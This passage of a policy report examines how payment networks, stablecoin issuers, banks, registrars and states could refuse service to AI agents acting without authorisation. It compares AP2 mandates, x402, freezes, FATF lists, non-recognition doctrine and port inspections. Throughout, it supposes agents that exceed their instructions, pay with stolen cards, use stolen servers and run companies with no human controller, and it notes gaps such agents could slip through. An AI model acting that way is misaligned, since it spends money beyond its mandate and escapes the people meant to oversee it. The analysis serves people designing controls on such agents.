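Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals more directly with agents that exceed their instructions. It records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that the agent makes alone. If the shopkeeper lets the agent rent one server on its own for up to $50, the purchase works as follows.

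1. The agent drafts mandates that set out these limits. A confirmation screen shows them to the shopkeeper, who signs. The screen may not rely on a language model, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.
2. The agent chooses a server, and the host sends back a signed description of the order and its price.
3. The agent signs mandates for that particular order and attaches the ones the shopkeeper signed.
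4. The company that holds the shopkeeper's payment details checks the payment against the limits. If it passes, the company releases a payment credential for that purchase.
5. The host checks the order against the limits that concern it, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits the order.
6. The host and the processor each return a signed receipt that records whether they accepted or rejected the purchase.

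If the shopkeeper had only asked for a price comparison, no mandate would cover a purchase, and both the host and the company holding the payment details would have to refuse it. A broad mandate offers less protection. If the shopkeeper had approved up to $500 of "business services", the agent could rent unneeded servers and pass every check.

Mastercard has added a similar record, called Verifiable Intent, to Agent Pay. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as an audit trail that all parties can consult in a dispute.

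| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard's Agent Pay | Google's AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent presents | A signed request marked as browsing or paying, with customer and payment data | A signed request and a token issued for the agent's use | Mandates signed by the user, or by the agent within limits the user signed |
| Who vouches for it | Visa | Mastercard | The user, or an agent provider on a trusted list |
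| Who bears the loss | Usually the card issuer for fraud; unsettled for an agent's mistakes | The same | Not fixed by the protocol, though the mandates can serve as evidence |
| What happens without credentials | The shop may block the agent or treat it as an ordinary visitor | It gets no agent token, and the shop may block it | The protocol requires a refusal, but the shop may accept another form of payment |

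### How widely companies use these schemes

Visa and Mastercard have processed live agent payments since December 2025, according to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers. In November 2026 Visa (2026) announced that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined its programme to prepare for agent payments. It was also opening the programme to merchants and payment companies, and the more than 140 initial participants are still testing.

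AI agents make few payments. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive, discussing third-quarter results, called this the market's "early days" and said volumes were not yet significant. A host that admitted only registered agents would therefore turn away many agents sent by legitimate customers.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

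A company has more reason to refuse a doubtful payment if it will bear the loss. Suresh's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* finds the rules on fraud fairly clear. If the agent authenticates properly and uses a valid token, the issuer generally bears the loss from fraud, and the cardholder can still dispute the charge. Nobody has settled who pays when a genuine agent misunderstands its instructions or exceeds them.

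Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that serves merchants, and wants rules that do not burden them unduly. She warns that card issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no signed record of what the shopper authorised. If she is right, a host has a financial reason to demand such a record even though no law or network requires it to. Since April 2026, American Express has given its cardholders a reason to use registered agents by promising to protect purchases made through them.

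Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that British regulators could borrow from the rules on scams that trick victims into sending money. Under those rules, the sending and receiving payment firms split the reimbursement equally, up to £85,000. A similar rule for agent fraud would give both firms a reason to look for suspicious agents. But ordinary warning signs may mislead them, because many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payments as evidence of a hijacked account, and a legitimate agent may also pay that way.

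### Refusals that the law already requires

The law requires payment companies to refuse some customers, whatever their own policies on AI agents. A US bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check them well enough to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. EU law forbids banks to keep anonymous accounts and generally requires them to turn away customers they cannot identify. Banks must also comply with sanctions and report suspicious transactions. These binding rules should therefore apply when an AI agent tries to open a bank account in an invented name, even though they were not written with agents in mind.

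Like other sign-up checks, a bank's identity check helps much less with existing accounts, and the bank has no general duty to ask who chose each purchase. If the account holder has died or dissolved the company, the bank may eventually find out through its duty to keep customer information up to date, but perhaps not before the agent has spent the balance.

UK and EU payment firms must generally confirm an electronic payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. Freshfields notes that an agent cannot provide these in the usual way, and that no current rule expressly covers authentication by software. One solution is a short-lived token showing that the user has already passed the check. The firm must refuse a payment that needs authentication and lacks it, whether an agent or a human thief attempts it.

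Payment companies can mostly choose whether to register agents, limit their tokens or decline a payment because it looks odd. Shops can mostly choose whether to turn away unregistered agents. Anti-money-laundering law generally doesn't require an ordinary hosting company to identify a customer who buys a $40 server.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a digital currency whose issuer aims to keep each unit at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Circle issues USDC and Tether issues USDT. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, records how many coins each address holds, and whoever has an address's private key can spend its coins. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent can't get a bank account without identity and money-laundering checks, but that software can control a blockchain address without one.

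The issuer still has considerable power over its own coins. A freeze works like this:

1. Police, a court, a victim or the issuer's own staff identify an address.
2. The issuer decides to freeze it, either because a legal order requires this or because its terms allow it.
3. An authorised employee sends an instruction to the stablecoin's program, which adds the address to a blocked list.
4. From then on, the program rejects every transfer of that stablecoin from the address.

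Freezing an address leaves its coins where they are, but the agent can't spend them even though it still has the private key. The freeze doesn't affect coins that the address has already paid out.

Issuers freeze coins voluntarily as well as under legal obligation. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency, after the US Treasury sanctioned it. In November 2023 Tether announced that it had voluntarily frozen about $225 million of its coins linked to a human-trafficking and scam ring that US authorities were investigating.

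The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, requires the stablecoin issuers it covers to be technically able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. It also places them under the main US anti-money-laundering statute. The Act does not specifically require issuers to freeze the coins of unauthorised AI agents, so without a lawful order an issuer would have to decide for itself whether to freeze them.

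### Paying for a web service through x402

Some web services let software pay in stablecoins without first opening an account. They use x402, a protocol developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long gone almost unused. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey this and other blockchain payment systems for agents. A typical x402 payment has six steps:

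1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a data file or an hour of computing.
2. The website replies with its price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its private key, signs an authorisation to transfer that amount.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The website usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company or program that checks it and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
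6. Once the transfer has gone through, the website delivers what the agent paid for.

The seller sees a valid payment and an address but doesn't have to learn a name in these steps. This suits very small purchases, because buyers don't have to register with every seller. Zhang and colleagues point out that card networks authorise each payment separately, which makes them poorly suited to a stream of tiny payments.

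As with a signed web request, the signature does not show that the agent's principal wanted the purchase. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems. They also warn that an agent might pay for a service and not receive it.

Several people and companies could still refuse an x402 payment:

- The seller can decline an address, or require an account with an identity check before it accepts any payment.
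- The facilitator can decline to submit the transfer, for example because the address is on a sanctions list. The seller may then use another facilitator.
- The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the address.
- A company that keeps the private key on the customer's behalf can decline to sign. An agent that holds its own key does not depend on such a company.
- An exchange that sells stablecoins for ordinary money can turn the buyer away, and in many countries it must do so if it can't identify the buyer.
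- The principal can use a wallet that enforces a spending limit. A program on the blockchain then rejects any payment above that limit, even if the agent has signed it.

Payment companies are also moving into stablecoins and could apply some of the card networks' rules to stablecoin payments. In February 2026 Stripe began a trial that lets businesses charge AI agents in USDC through x402. A business that joins has a contract with Stripe, so Stripe could set conditions on which agents the business may serve. GLEIF cites public reports from June that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard were working together on a stablecoin platform, and notes that this would raise questions about concentration. A shared platform would give a few companies more power to refuse agents, but would also give them more power over everyone else who pays through it.

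### A $40 hosting bill, paid three ways

An agent tries to pay a host $40 for a month's use of a server. The table shows who could refuse the payment, or respond to it afterwards, under each method.

| Who can act | Stolen card | Principal's tokenised card | Stablecoin through x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever supplies the means of payment | The issuer can cancel the card once the holder reports the theft | The network can decline to register the agent, and the issuer can decline to allow a token | An exchange can decline to sell the coins |
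| The host | Can reject a suspicious order or ask for more proof | Can require a mandate that covers the order | Can decline x402 payments or insist on an account |
| Whoever passes the payment on | The acquirer or network can block it | The network can reject a token used outside its limits | The facilitator can decline to submit it |
| The issuer of the card or coin | Can decline, and in the UK and EU must generally ask for a second proof of identity | Can decline or ask the cardholder to confirm | Can block the payment if it has already frozen the address |
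| Anyone affected, after payment | The cardholder can dispute the charge | The cardholder can cancel the token and may dispute the charge | The host can refund the money, and the coin's issuer can freeze what is left |

All the companies involved have a reason to refuse the stolen card, but a $40 purchase is small and ordinary and may not attract attention. If the issuer approves it without further authentication, the cardholder may notice only when the statement arrives. The issuer then reverses the payment and replaces the card. The host usually loses the $40 and often pays a fee. By then the agent may have used the server for most of the month.

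If the shopkeeper's tokenised card has a $20 limit, the payment fails. If the limit is $50 and the shopkeeper had asked the agent only to compare prices, the payment may go through, because a spending limit does not specify what the agent was asked to do. An AP2 mandate or a request for the shopkeeper's confirmation would stop it. If the payment goes through, the issuer knows whose card it is, and the shopkeeper can cancel the token without replacing the card.

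Suppose the agent pays the host $40 a month in the stablecoin, from an address it controls that holds $400, enough for ten months. If the issuer freezes the address after the third payment, the agent can't use the remaining $280, but the host keeps the $120 already paid. The host can then stop the server when the fourth payment fails. But someone first has to give the issuer a reason to look into such small payments, and a host that never asked for a name may not know that anything is wrong.

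## Can states agree not to recognise an agent's claims without a treaty?

An agent can pay for a server in stablecoins without giving a name. But it needs a legal form that only a state can provide, such as a company, to open a bank account or sue a customer who hasn't paid. A licensing state is one that registers companies or licenses banks, payment firms and network operators, and so can grant or deny an agent-run entity a legal form.

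States do not need a treaty to agree to withhold recognition from an agent's claims. They can use soft law, meaning recommendations, declarations and memoranda that they agree to follow but that are not legally binding. However, a bank or registrar can refuse a customer only if its own country's law allows it, whatever its government has promised other states.

One possible model is non-recognition, a refusal to give legal or practical effect to a status or claim because of how someone obtained it. States developed it to deal with conquered territory.

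### How states refuse to recognise a conquest

In September 1931 the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and soon declared it a new state. The US government wanted neither war nor economic sanctions. On 7 January 1932 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of State, sent the same note to Japan and China. He wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)* (1932) that the United States did not intend to recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the Pact of Paris, a 1928 treaty against war. Most members of the League of Nations took the same position.

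The note had little effect. Japan kept Manchuria and attacked Shanghai later that year, and the U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine* calls the policy "incredibly ineffectual". Japan could do without the legal status Stimson withheld because its army already controlled the territory.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set out what non-recognition requires in a case about Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended in 1966. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* concluded that UN members must not make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf, must withdraw their consular agents from the territory and avoid economic dealings that might entrench South African control. The opinion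 was not itself binding, but it interpreted a binding Security Council decision.

The Court made an exception to protect the people of Namibia. South Africa's official acts there were invalid, but other states could not ignore the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because doing so would hurt only the inhabitants. According to the ICJ's summary, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa*, two judges agreed that South Africa's presence was illegal but thought the majority had given non-recognition too broad an effect.

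Article 41 of the articles on state responsibility, which a UN commission of lawyers completed in 2001, turns this practice into a general rule. It applies to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on aggression. Other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. The United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, a commentary on the rule, explains that it also forbids acts that imply recognition. The offending state cannot cure the breach by recognising its own gains or by pressing its victim to accept them. The articles are not a treaty, but the commentary cites state practice and decisions of the International Court of Justice in support of the duty of non-recognition.

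States can also coordinate non-recognition through a non-binding vote. On 27 March 2014, eleven days after a referendum in Russian-occupied Crimea, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 68/262 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. It called on states and international organisations not to recognise any change in Crimea's status, and to avoid dealings that others might interpret as recognition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014) describes the text as non-binding. States could hardly have negotiated a treaty in eleven days. But Russia kept Crimea despite the resolution, much as Japan had kept Manchuria despite non-recognition.

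### Why this is only an analogy for AI agents

The doctrine of non-recognition concerns unlawful acts by states. An AI agent is not a state, and using a stolen server does not breach a peremptory norm, so Article 41 of the Articles on State Responsibility does not oblige any government to disregard an agent's claims. A government that chose to disregard them would be relying on its own law.

The Manchurian case also suggests that a declaration alone would achieve little. An agent that controls a server can keep using it whether or not any state recognises its right to it. Non-recognition would affect the agent only if it led someone to withhold a service, such as a bank account or a court's help.

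The Namibian exception is easier to apply to AI agents. Suppose an agent-run company has sold translations to 200 customers and hired three human proofreaders. A state that refuses to recognise the company's claims could still let the customers keep what they bought and help the proofreaders recover their wages.

International law also distinguishes between dealing with a wrongdoer and accepting its claims. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the ICJ held that granting a state immunity from a lawsuit does not mean recognising its conduct as lawful. In the same way, a host could answer an agent's emails, or a court could freeze an account the agent uses, without accepting that the agent owns anything.

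### How the FATF puts pressure on states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It is not based on a treaty. Governments write its recommendations into their own laws, evaluate one another and discuss the results at FATF meetings. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions and observers in its global network.

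The FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the "grey list" have committed to an action plan, and the FATF monitors their progress (FATF, 2026). The "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls on its members, and urges all other countries, to apply extra checks to transactions with countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as limiting financial dealings (FATF, 2025).

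The FATF's requests go to governments, but banks do most of the work of carrying them out. The lists do not bind banks directly. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) states that US banks' legal duties come from US law, and that grey-listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer connected with a listed country.

Grey-listing still appears to be costly. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that it reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used data from SWIFT, the bank messaging network, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Countries on the list often have other economic problems, and statistical methods can only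 partly separate the effects of those problems from the effect of listing.

These costs give governments a reason to reform. Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024 and left it on 30 October 2026. Its reforms included closer supervision of banks and better access to information on who owns companies, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). These are the kind of changes the FATF asks for, though one country's case does not prove that listing caused them.

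The FATF tries to limit the harm to ordinary people. Its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and the FATF has warned that measures against Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that workers send home. The fall in payments that Collin and colleagues found suggests that these steps do not fully protect people. A bank may drop customers in a listed country because it decides they are not worth the trouble, even though nobody has asked it to.

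The FATF's standards already require each country to ensure that its authorities can find out which people ultimately own or control a company. A state that registered companies run by agents with no human behind them would have trouble meeting that standard, and the FATF could raise this in its next evaluation. Such pressure could reach the British Virgin Islands, where businesses from around the world register companies. It is one of the 18 places on the FATF's list as of October 2026.

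The FATF is also paying more attention to the digital currencies that an agent can use without a bank. At the October meeting, members agreed to speed up the application of its standards in places with significant virtual asset activity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. Those standards cover the exchanges where an agent, or its customers, would turn stablecoins into ordinary money.

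### How ports deal with unsafe foreign ships

Shipping has long had a problem similar to the one posed by agent-run companies. A ship sails under the flag of the state that registers it. That state is supposed to make sure the ship is safe, but some states collect the registration fee and check very little.

In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, in which they agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. The memorandum is not a treaty, but it is only partly an example of soft law, because the safety rules that inspectors apply come mostly from treaties, and EU law has since made the inspections compulsory for EU members.

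Port authorities choose which ships to inspect according to risk, which depends on factors such as a ship's age, its type and the record of its flag state. Inspectors check the ship's certificates and condition. The owner gets a deadline to fix minor defects, but if the defects make the ship dangerous, the port authority detains it until the owner has repaired it. Ships detained repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region.

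Shipowners have good reason to comply, because a detained ship earns nothing and a ship with a clean record faces fewer inspections. A flag state cannot shield its ships by staying out of a safety treaty, because inspectors give those ships "no more favourable treatment" than ships from states that have joined.

The safeguards mainly protect the owner and crew. An owner can appeal against a detention and claim compensation if it was unjustified, and a banned ship may still enter a port in an emergency.

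Using Swedish data from 1996 to 2001, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found that the number of defects on ships fell by 63 per cent between one inspection and the next. Some of this fall may be chance, because inspectors pick ships that look risky, and a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will often be in better condition at the next. Owners may also repair what inspectors check and neglect the rest. Even so, the result is more encouraging than the history of Manchuria, where the other side lost nothing it needed.

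Port inspections also avoid a weakness of the FATF's lists, which stigmatise honest businesses in grey-listed countries until their governments reform. An inspector judges each ship individually, so a sound ship from a badly run registry can continue its voyage.

### A company run by an agent asks for service abroad

Suppose an agent registers a translation company in state A. No human being owns the company, directs it or knows that it exists. The agent then asks for three things in state B: a bank account, a domain name and a court's help in recovering €2,000 from a customer. (If a human owner had approved the company and accepted responsibility for it, the agent would not be unauthorised, and B would have little reason to treat it differently from any other foreign firm.)

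State A could have prevented this. British law, for instance, requires every company to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. A person who lends their name as director for a fee could still pass these checks. Once a British registrar issues a certificate of incorporation, it is conclusive evidence that the company is duly registered, so a mistaken registration is hard to undo without dissolving the company.

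**Does the company exist in B?** Courts usually decide this under the law of the place where the company was formed, even when that place's status is politically disputed. Under the Foreign Corporations Act 1991, British courts can accept that a company exists if it was formed in a territory that Britain does not recognise as a state, provided the territory has a settled court system. Like the Namibian exception, this protects people who deal with the company from the effects of a dispute over who governs the territory.

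If A and B are both EU members, B has even less room to object. In *Überseering* (2002), German courts refused to let a Dutch company sue over defective building work because they thought its real centre had moved to Germany. The EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had to accept the company's capacity to sue. A joint declaration by EU governments could not override this rule. B could act against fraud in a particular case, but a blanket refusal to recognise agent-run companies from other EU states would probably need a change in EU law.

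Companies from outside the EU have less protection. Some European courts still look at where a company is actually managed, and may deny it the status of a foreign company if it is managed locally. An agent that runs on rented servers in three countries has no obvious place of management, so the courts would have to decide how to apply this test to it.

Even if B accepts that the company exists, its banks must find out who is behind it before opening an account. US rules generally require a bank to identify a human being with significant responsibility for managing the company. In the EU, a bank that cannot find a human owner must identify the company's senior managers. The translation company cannot truthfully name anyone, so the bank should refuse the account, whether or not B has made a declaration about AI agents. But the bank has to notice if the named manager is invented, or is a real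 person who knows nothing about the business. A short video call with the supposed manager might reveal either.

**The domain name.** Of the three services, a domain name is probably the easiest for the agent to get. Some national registries, such as Canada's, accept only applicants with a connection to the country, so the company may be ineligible for a name under B's national ending. EU law also requires registries and registrars to collect and verify contact details. But a registered company with a working email address and telephone number may pass these checks, and names ending in ".com" are open to applicants from anywhere.

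A foreign company that regularly does business in a US state must register there, and most states will not let it sue in their courts until it has. Its contracts remain valid in the meantime, and others can still sue it. Courts in many countries also require a company to appear through a lawyer, who will want to know who is giving the instructions.

If the translation company gets past these obstacles, B's court may well hear the claim, because dismissing it would let the customer keep €2,000 worth of translations without paying and deprive the company's unpaid proofreaders of money that could have covered their wages. If its procedure allows, the court could instead rule that the customer owes the money and have someone hold it until a responsible person comes forward or the creditors have been paid.

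### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have addressed a different question, whether an AI system can be a legal person. Idaho ruled this out in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249 of 2024 is the closest of these laws to non-recognition, because it forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood for AI as well as to grant it. If a foreign country declared an AI system a person, Utah's authorities could not treat it as one under state law.

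Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, including financial accounts, and from managing companies. It would also make people and companies responsible for harm that AI systems cause. A Missouri bill of the same year, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, takes a similar approach.

A ban on AI personhood would not stop the translation company. The company is a legal person because state A registered it, and the agent doesn't claim to be one. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers is more relevant, but a state can generally impose such a rule only on companies formed under its own law, because US courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management.

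The bans also leave open who owns the money in an account that an agent opened. Suppose a bank discovers that an agent opened an account under an invented name, and the account holds €400. Under Idaho's law, the agent has no right to the money, but the law does not settle whether the money belongs to the agent's principal, to customers who paid for work they never received or to the victim of a stolen card. The contract rules described earlier help to sort out these claims, and they would give the same answer if no state had passed a personhood ban.

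When the owner of property is missing or unknown, courts can use an old method, the action *in rem*, in which a court takes authority over the property itself and decides who is entitled to it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) gives the example of *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Nobody thought the casks were legal persons, but this form of action let the court bind everyone with an interest in the wine. A court could treat the €400 in the same way if its rules allow such an action for bank balances, and the agent would not need to be a party.

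### If one state made an AI system a legal person

Everything so far assumes that the agent has no legal status of its own. However, Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sees "little question" that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and he expects that other states would probably recognise it.

His prediction fits the way states treat companies. A French court lets a Delaware company enforce a contract without asking whether the company should exist. If state A created a new type of legal person for AI systems, and that person could own property and be sued, a court elsewhere might treat it as another unfamiliar foreign entity. Some legal systems already recognise unusual legal persons. Chesterman mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

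Recognition may not be so automatic, because courts can usually refuse to apply foreign law that offends a basic policy of their own country, and a personhood ban would be good evidence of such a policy. Alexander and colleagues expect countries to deal with increasingly human-like AI in different ways, and warn of conflicts between their laws. The examples of AI "status" so far are weak evidence either way. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but Chesterman regards this as a publicity stunt, and no foreign court had to decide what Sophia could own as a result.

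Chesterman thinks states should not grant AI systems legal personality at present. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any injuries it caused, but the car would own nothing. His prediction supports an early agreement among states that share his concern, because once companies have signed contracts with an entity that one state recognises, other states will find it harder to refuse recognition without harming those companies.

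But an agreement would need room for revision. Alexander and colleagues accept that the law should treat today's AI systems as objects, but argue that the law may eventually work better if it recognises some much more advanced systems as persons in their own right, with rights that a government could not simply withdraw. States that shared this view could give their agreement an end date, or limit it to systems for which no human or company accepts responsibility.

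### What a joint declaration could contain

It is unclear whether any state has signed a declaration not to recognise AI agents' claims. The statement that about 60 countries endorsed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 does not mention the idea, and neither do the reported terms of the White House Accord of September 2026. The table therefore shows how states could adapt each of the three models, not existing practice.

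| Model | What states would agree to do | Who could lose out by mistake | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recognition, as with Namibia | Reject an agent's own claim to money, accounts or a company | Customers, employees and creditors who dealt with the agent in good faith | Keep their contracts valid and let them claim against the assets |
| Lists, as at the FATF | Name states that register companies without an identifiable human controller | Every honest business registered in a listed state | Publish the criteria, set an action plan and remove the state once it has reformed |
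| Checks on arrival, as in ports | Ask each foreign company for a responsible human being before it gets certain services | Real owners who are slow to answer or lack the right documents | Allow time to reply, a right of appeal and compensation for unjustified refusals |

The version based on port inspections looks the most promising for agent-run companies. It would apply to companies from every state, whether or not that state had joined the agreement, and each company would be judged separately. Banks already make a similar check. States could extend the check to providers that currently ask customers for less information, such as those renting out large numbers of GPUs, although most states would need new domestic law to make private hosts take part.

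A list would put more pressure on a state that registers companies without asking who controls them, but it would also be more likely to hurt people who have nothing to do with AI agents. If its effects resembled those Collin and colleagues measured, a translator with an ordinary company in a listed state might no longer receive payments from foreign customers.

Whichever model states chose, they would have to define what they refused to recognise. "Claims by AI agents" is too broad, because it could cover an order that the shopkeeper's agent placed with permission. A narrower text might cover property or legal status that an AI system obtained without the permission of its principal or the rightful owner, and for which no person has since accepted responsibility. Under that wording, the shopkeeper could keep the €40 server by approving it afterwards.

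The declaration would also give officials no new powers. In the earlier example, a minister phoned ten hosts and got them to drop a news site. Signing a declaration first would not have made that call any more lawful. Each state would still need a domestic law that let its registrar strike off a company, for instance, and gave the company's creditors a chance to object.

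## How well have voluntary refusals worked before?

Companies have often cut off customers they considered harmful, even when no law or court order required it. None of the well-documented cases involved an AI agent. Most involved spammers, counterfeiters or criminal hosting companies, and one involved a publisher. All of these customers could look for a new supplier, as an unauthorised agent can, so the cases give some idea of how long replacing a supplier takes and how much it costs.

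### Why spammers depended on a few banks

A spammer who sells something needs many of the same services as an agent. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced one email that advertised Viagra for an online shop called Pharmacy Express. The email came from a botnet, a network of infected computers that one person or group controls. The shop had a domain name from a Russian registrar, a web server in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the customer's money, and the goods arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

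Any of these suppliers could have refused the shop. To find out which refusal would hurt spammers most, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, worked out which business was behind each shop and placed test orders. For 76 purchases, their card issuer could identify the bank that received the money. The payments went to only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

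Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, since one Russian registrar accounted for almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains. But spammers could replace a domain for less than a dollar and a server for as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took at least five days and often weeks. Levchenko and colleagues therefore considered banks the best target. They calculated how much spam each kind of refusal would affect, but didn't test any.

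Like Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, this bottleneck affects only agents that sell something and take cards for it.

### What happened when brand owners complained

In November 2011 brand owners began a campaign that tested this idea. Investigators bought counterfeit products and sent the evidence to the card networks. The networks identified each seller's bank and told it to act or face fines under the contracts described earlier.

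For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues placed test orders with 25 online pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software. Over two years they completed 429 orders, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in nearly every case the merchant account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

The table shows what happened to the researchers' next orders after a seller stopped using a merchant account. Sellers also abandon accounts for other reasons, so the accounts that no one complained about serve as a comparison.

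| After the account fell out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sale went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Next sale went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful order | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
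| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another. Banks commonly hold back 10 per cent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months, so a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. It is less clear that complaints stopped sales altogether. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint as without one, but that figure rests on six accounts, and a Latvian bank that several of these sellers used ran into a crisis in the same month. Pharmacies were slightly less likely to stop after a complaint.

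Better evidence that the software trade collapsed comes from the sellers. One told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the collapse to the persistence of the software company behind the complaints, which pursued every seller and each new account. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could therefore expect trouble almost immediately. Brand owners pursued pharmacies less thoroughly, but the pharmacy trade was also larger and more profitable, which may have helped it survive.

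Some sellers found ways around the complaints. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands. Pharmacies increasingly disguised their payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong business category rose from about a tenth in 2010 to close to 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. Some pharmacies also began to demand photo identification from buyers, apparently to keep out investigators, and one advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders now went through. A host that checks customers' identities might also lose some honest customers, although people who buy from illegal pharmacies have more reason than most to stay anonymous.

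Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that pressure on payments also limited services that attack websites for a fee. These services advertise to the public, as the pharmacies did, so an investigator can buy from one and see where the money goes. Investigators can't use this method on an AI agent that sells nothing.

### Who organised the refusals

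McCoy and colleagues trace the card networks' campaign to talks in 2010 between brand owners, payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property. In 2011 a trade association opened a website where its members could report counterfeit sellers, and took over identifying the sellers' merchant accounts. The European Commission brokered a similar memorandum between brand owners and online marketplaces that year.

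Natasha Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2017) examines these agreements and others like them. They were not legally binding, but Tusikov argues that governments got companies to accept them by suggesting that legislation or legal action might follow. In her account, the agreements put into practice much of the Stop Online Piracy Act, which the US Congress shelved in 2012 after mass protests. She objects that officials and companies negotiated them largely in private, and that website owners who lost service by mistake had few ways to appeal. Some of these refusals were therefore not fully voluntary, and US courts would now ask whether the official pressure had become coercion.

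Brand owners were also willing to pay investigators for months to pursue counterfeiters. They lost sales to every counterfeiter and could prove that a product was fake. Nobody has an obvious reason to pursue AI agents in the same way. The victim of a hijacked cloud account has reason to complain until the host returns the account, but little reason to follow the agent to its next host.

### What disconnecting McColo did to spam

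McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, had been warning about it for years. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. The infected computers in six botnets could no longer reach the servers that controlled them, according to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*.

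Spam fell at once, and Google (2009) measured a drop of 70 per cent. Clayton examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and confirmed a large fall there, but the effect varied greatly with the type of spam. The provider had rejected 900,000 emails to non-existent addresses on some days before the disconnection, and rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards.

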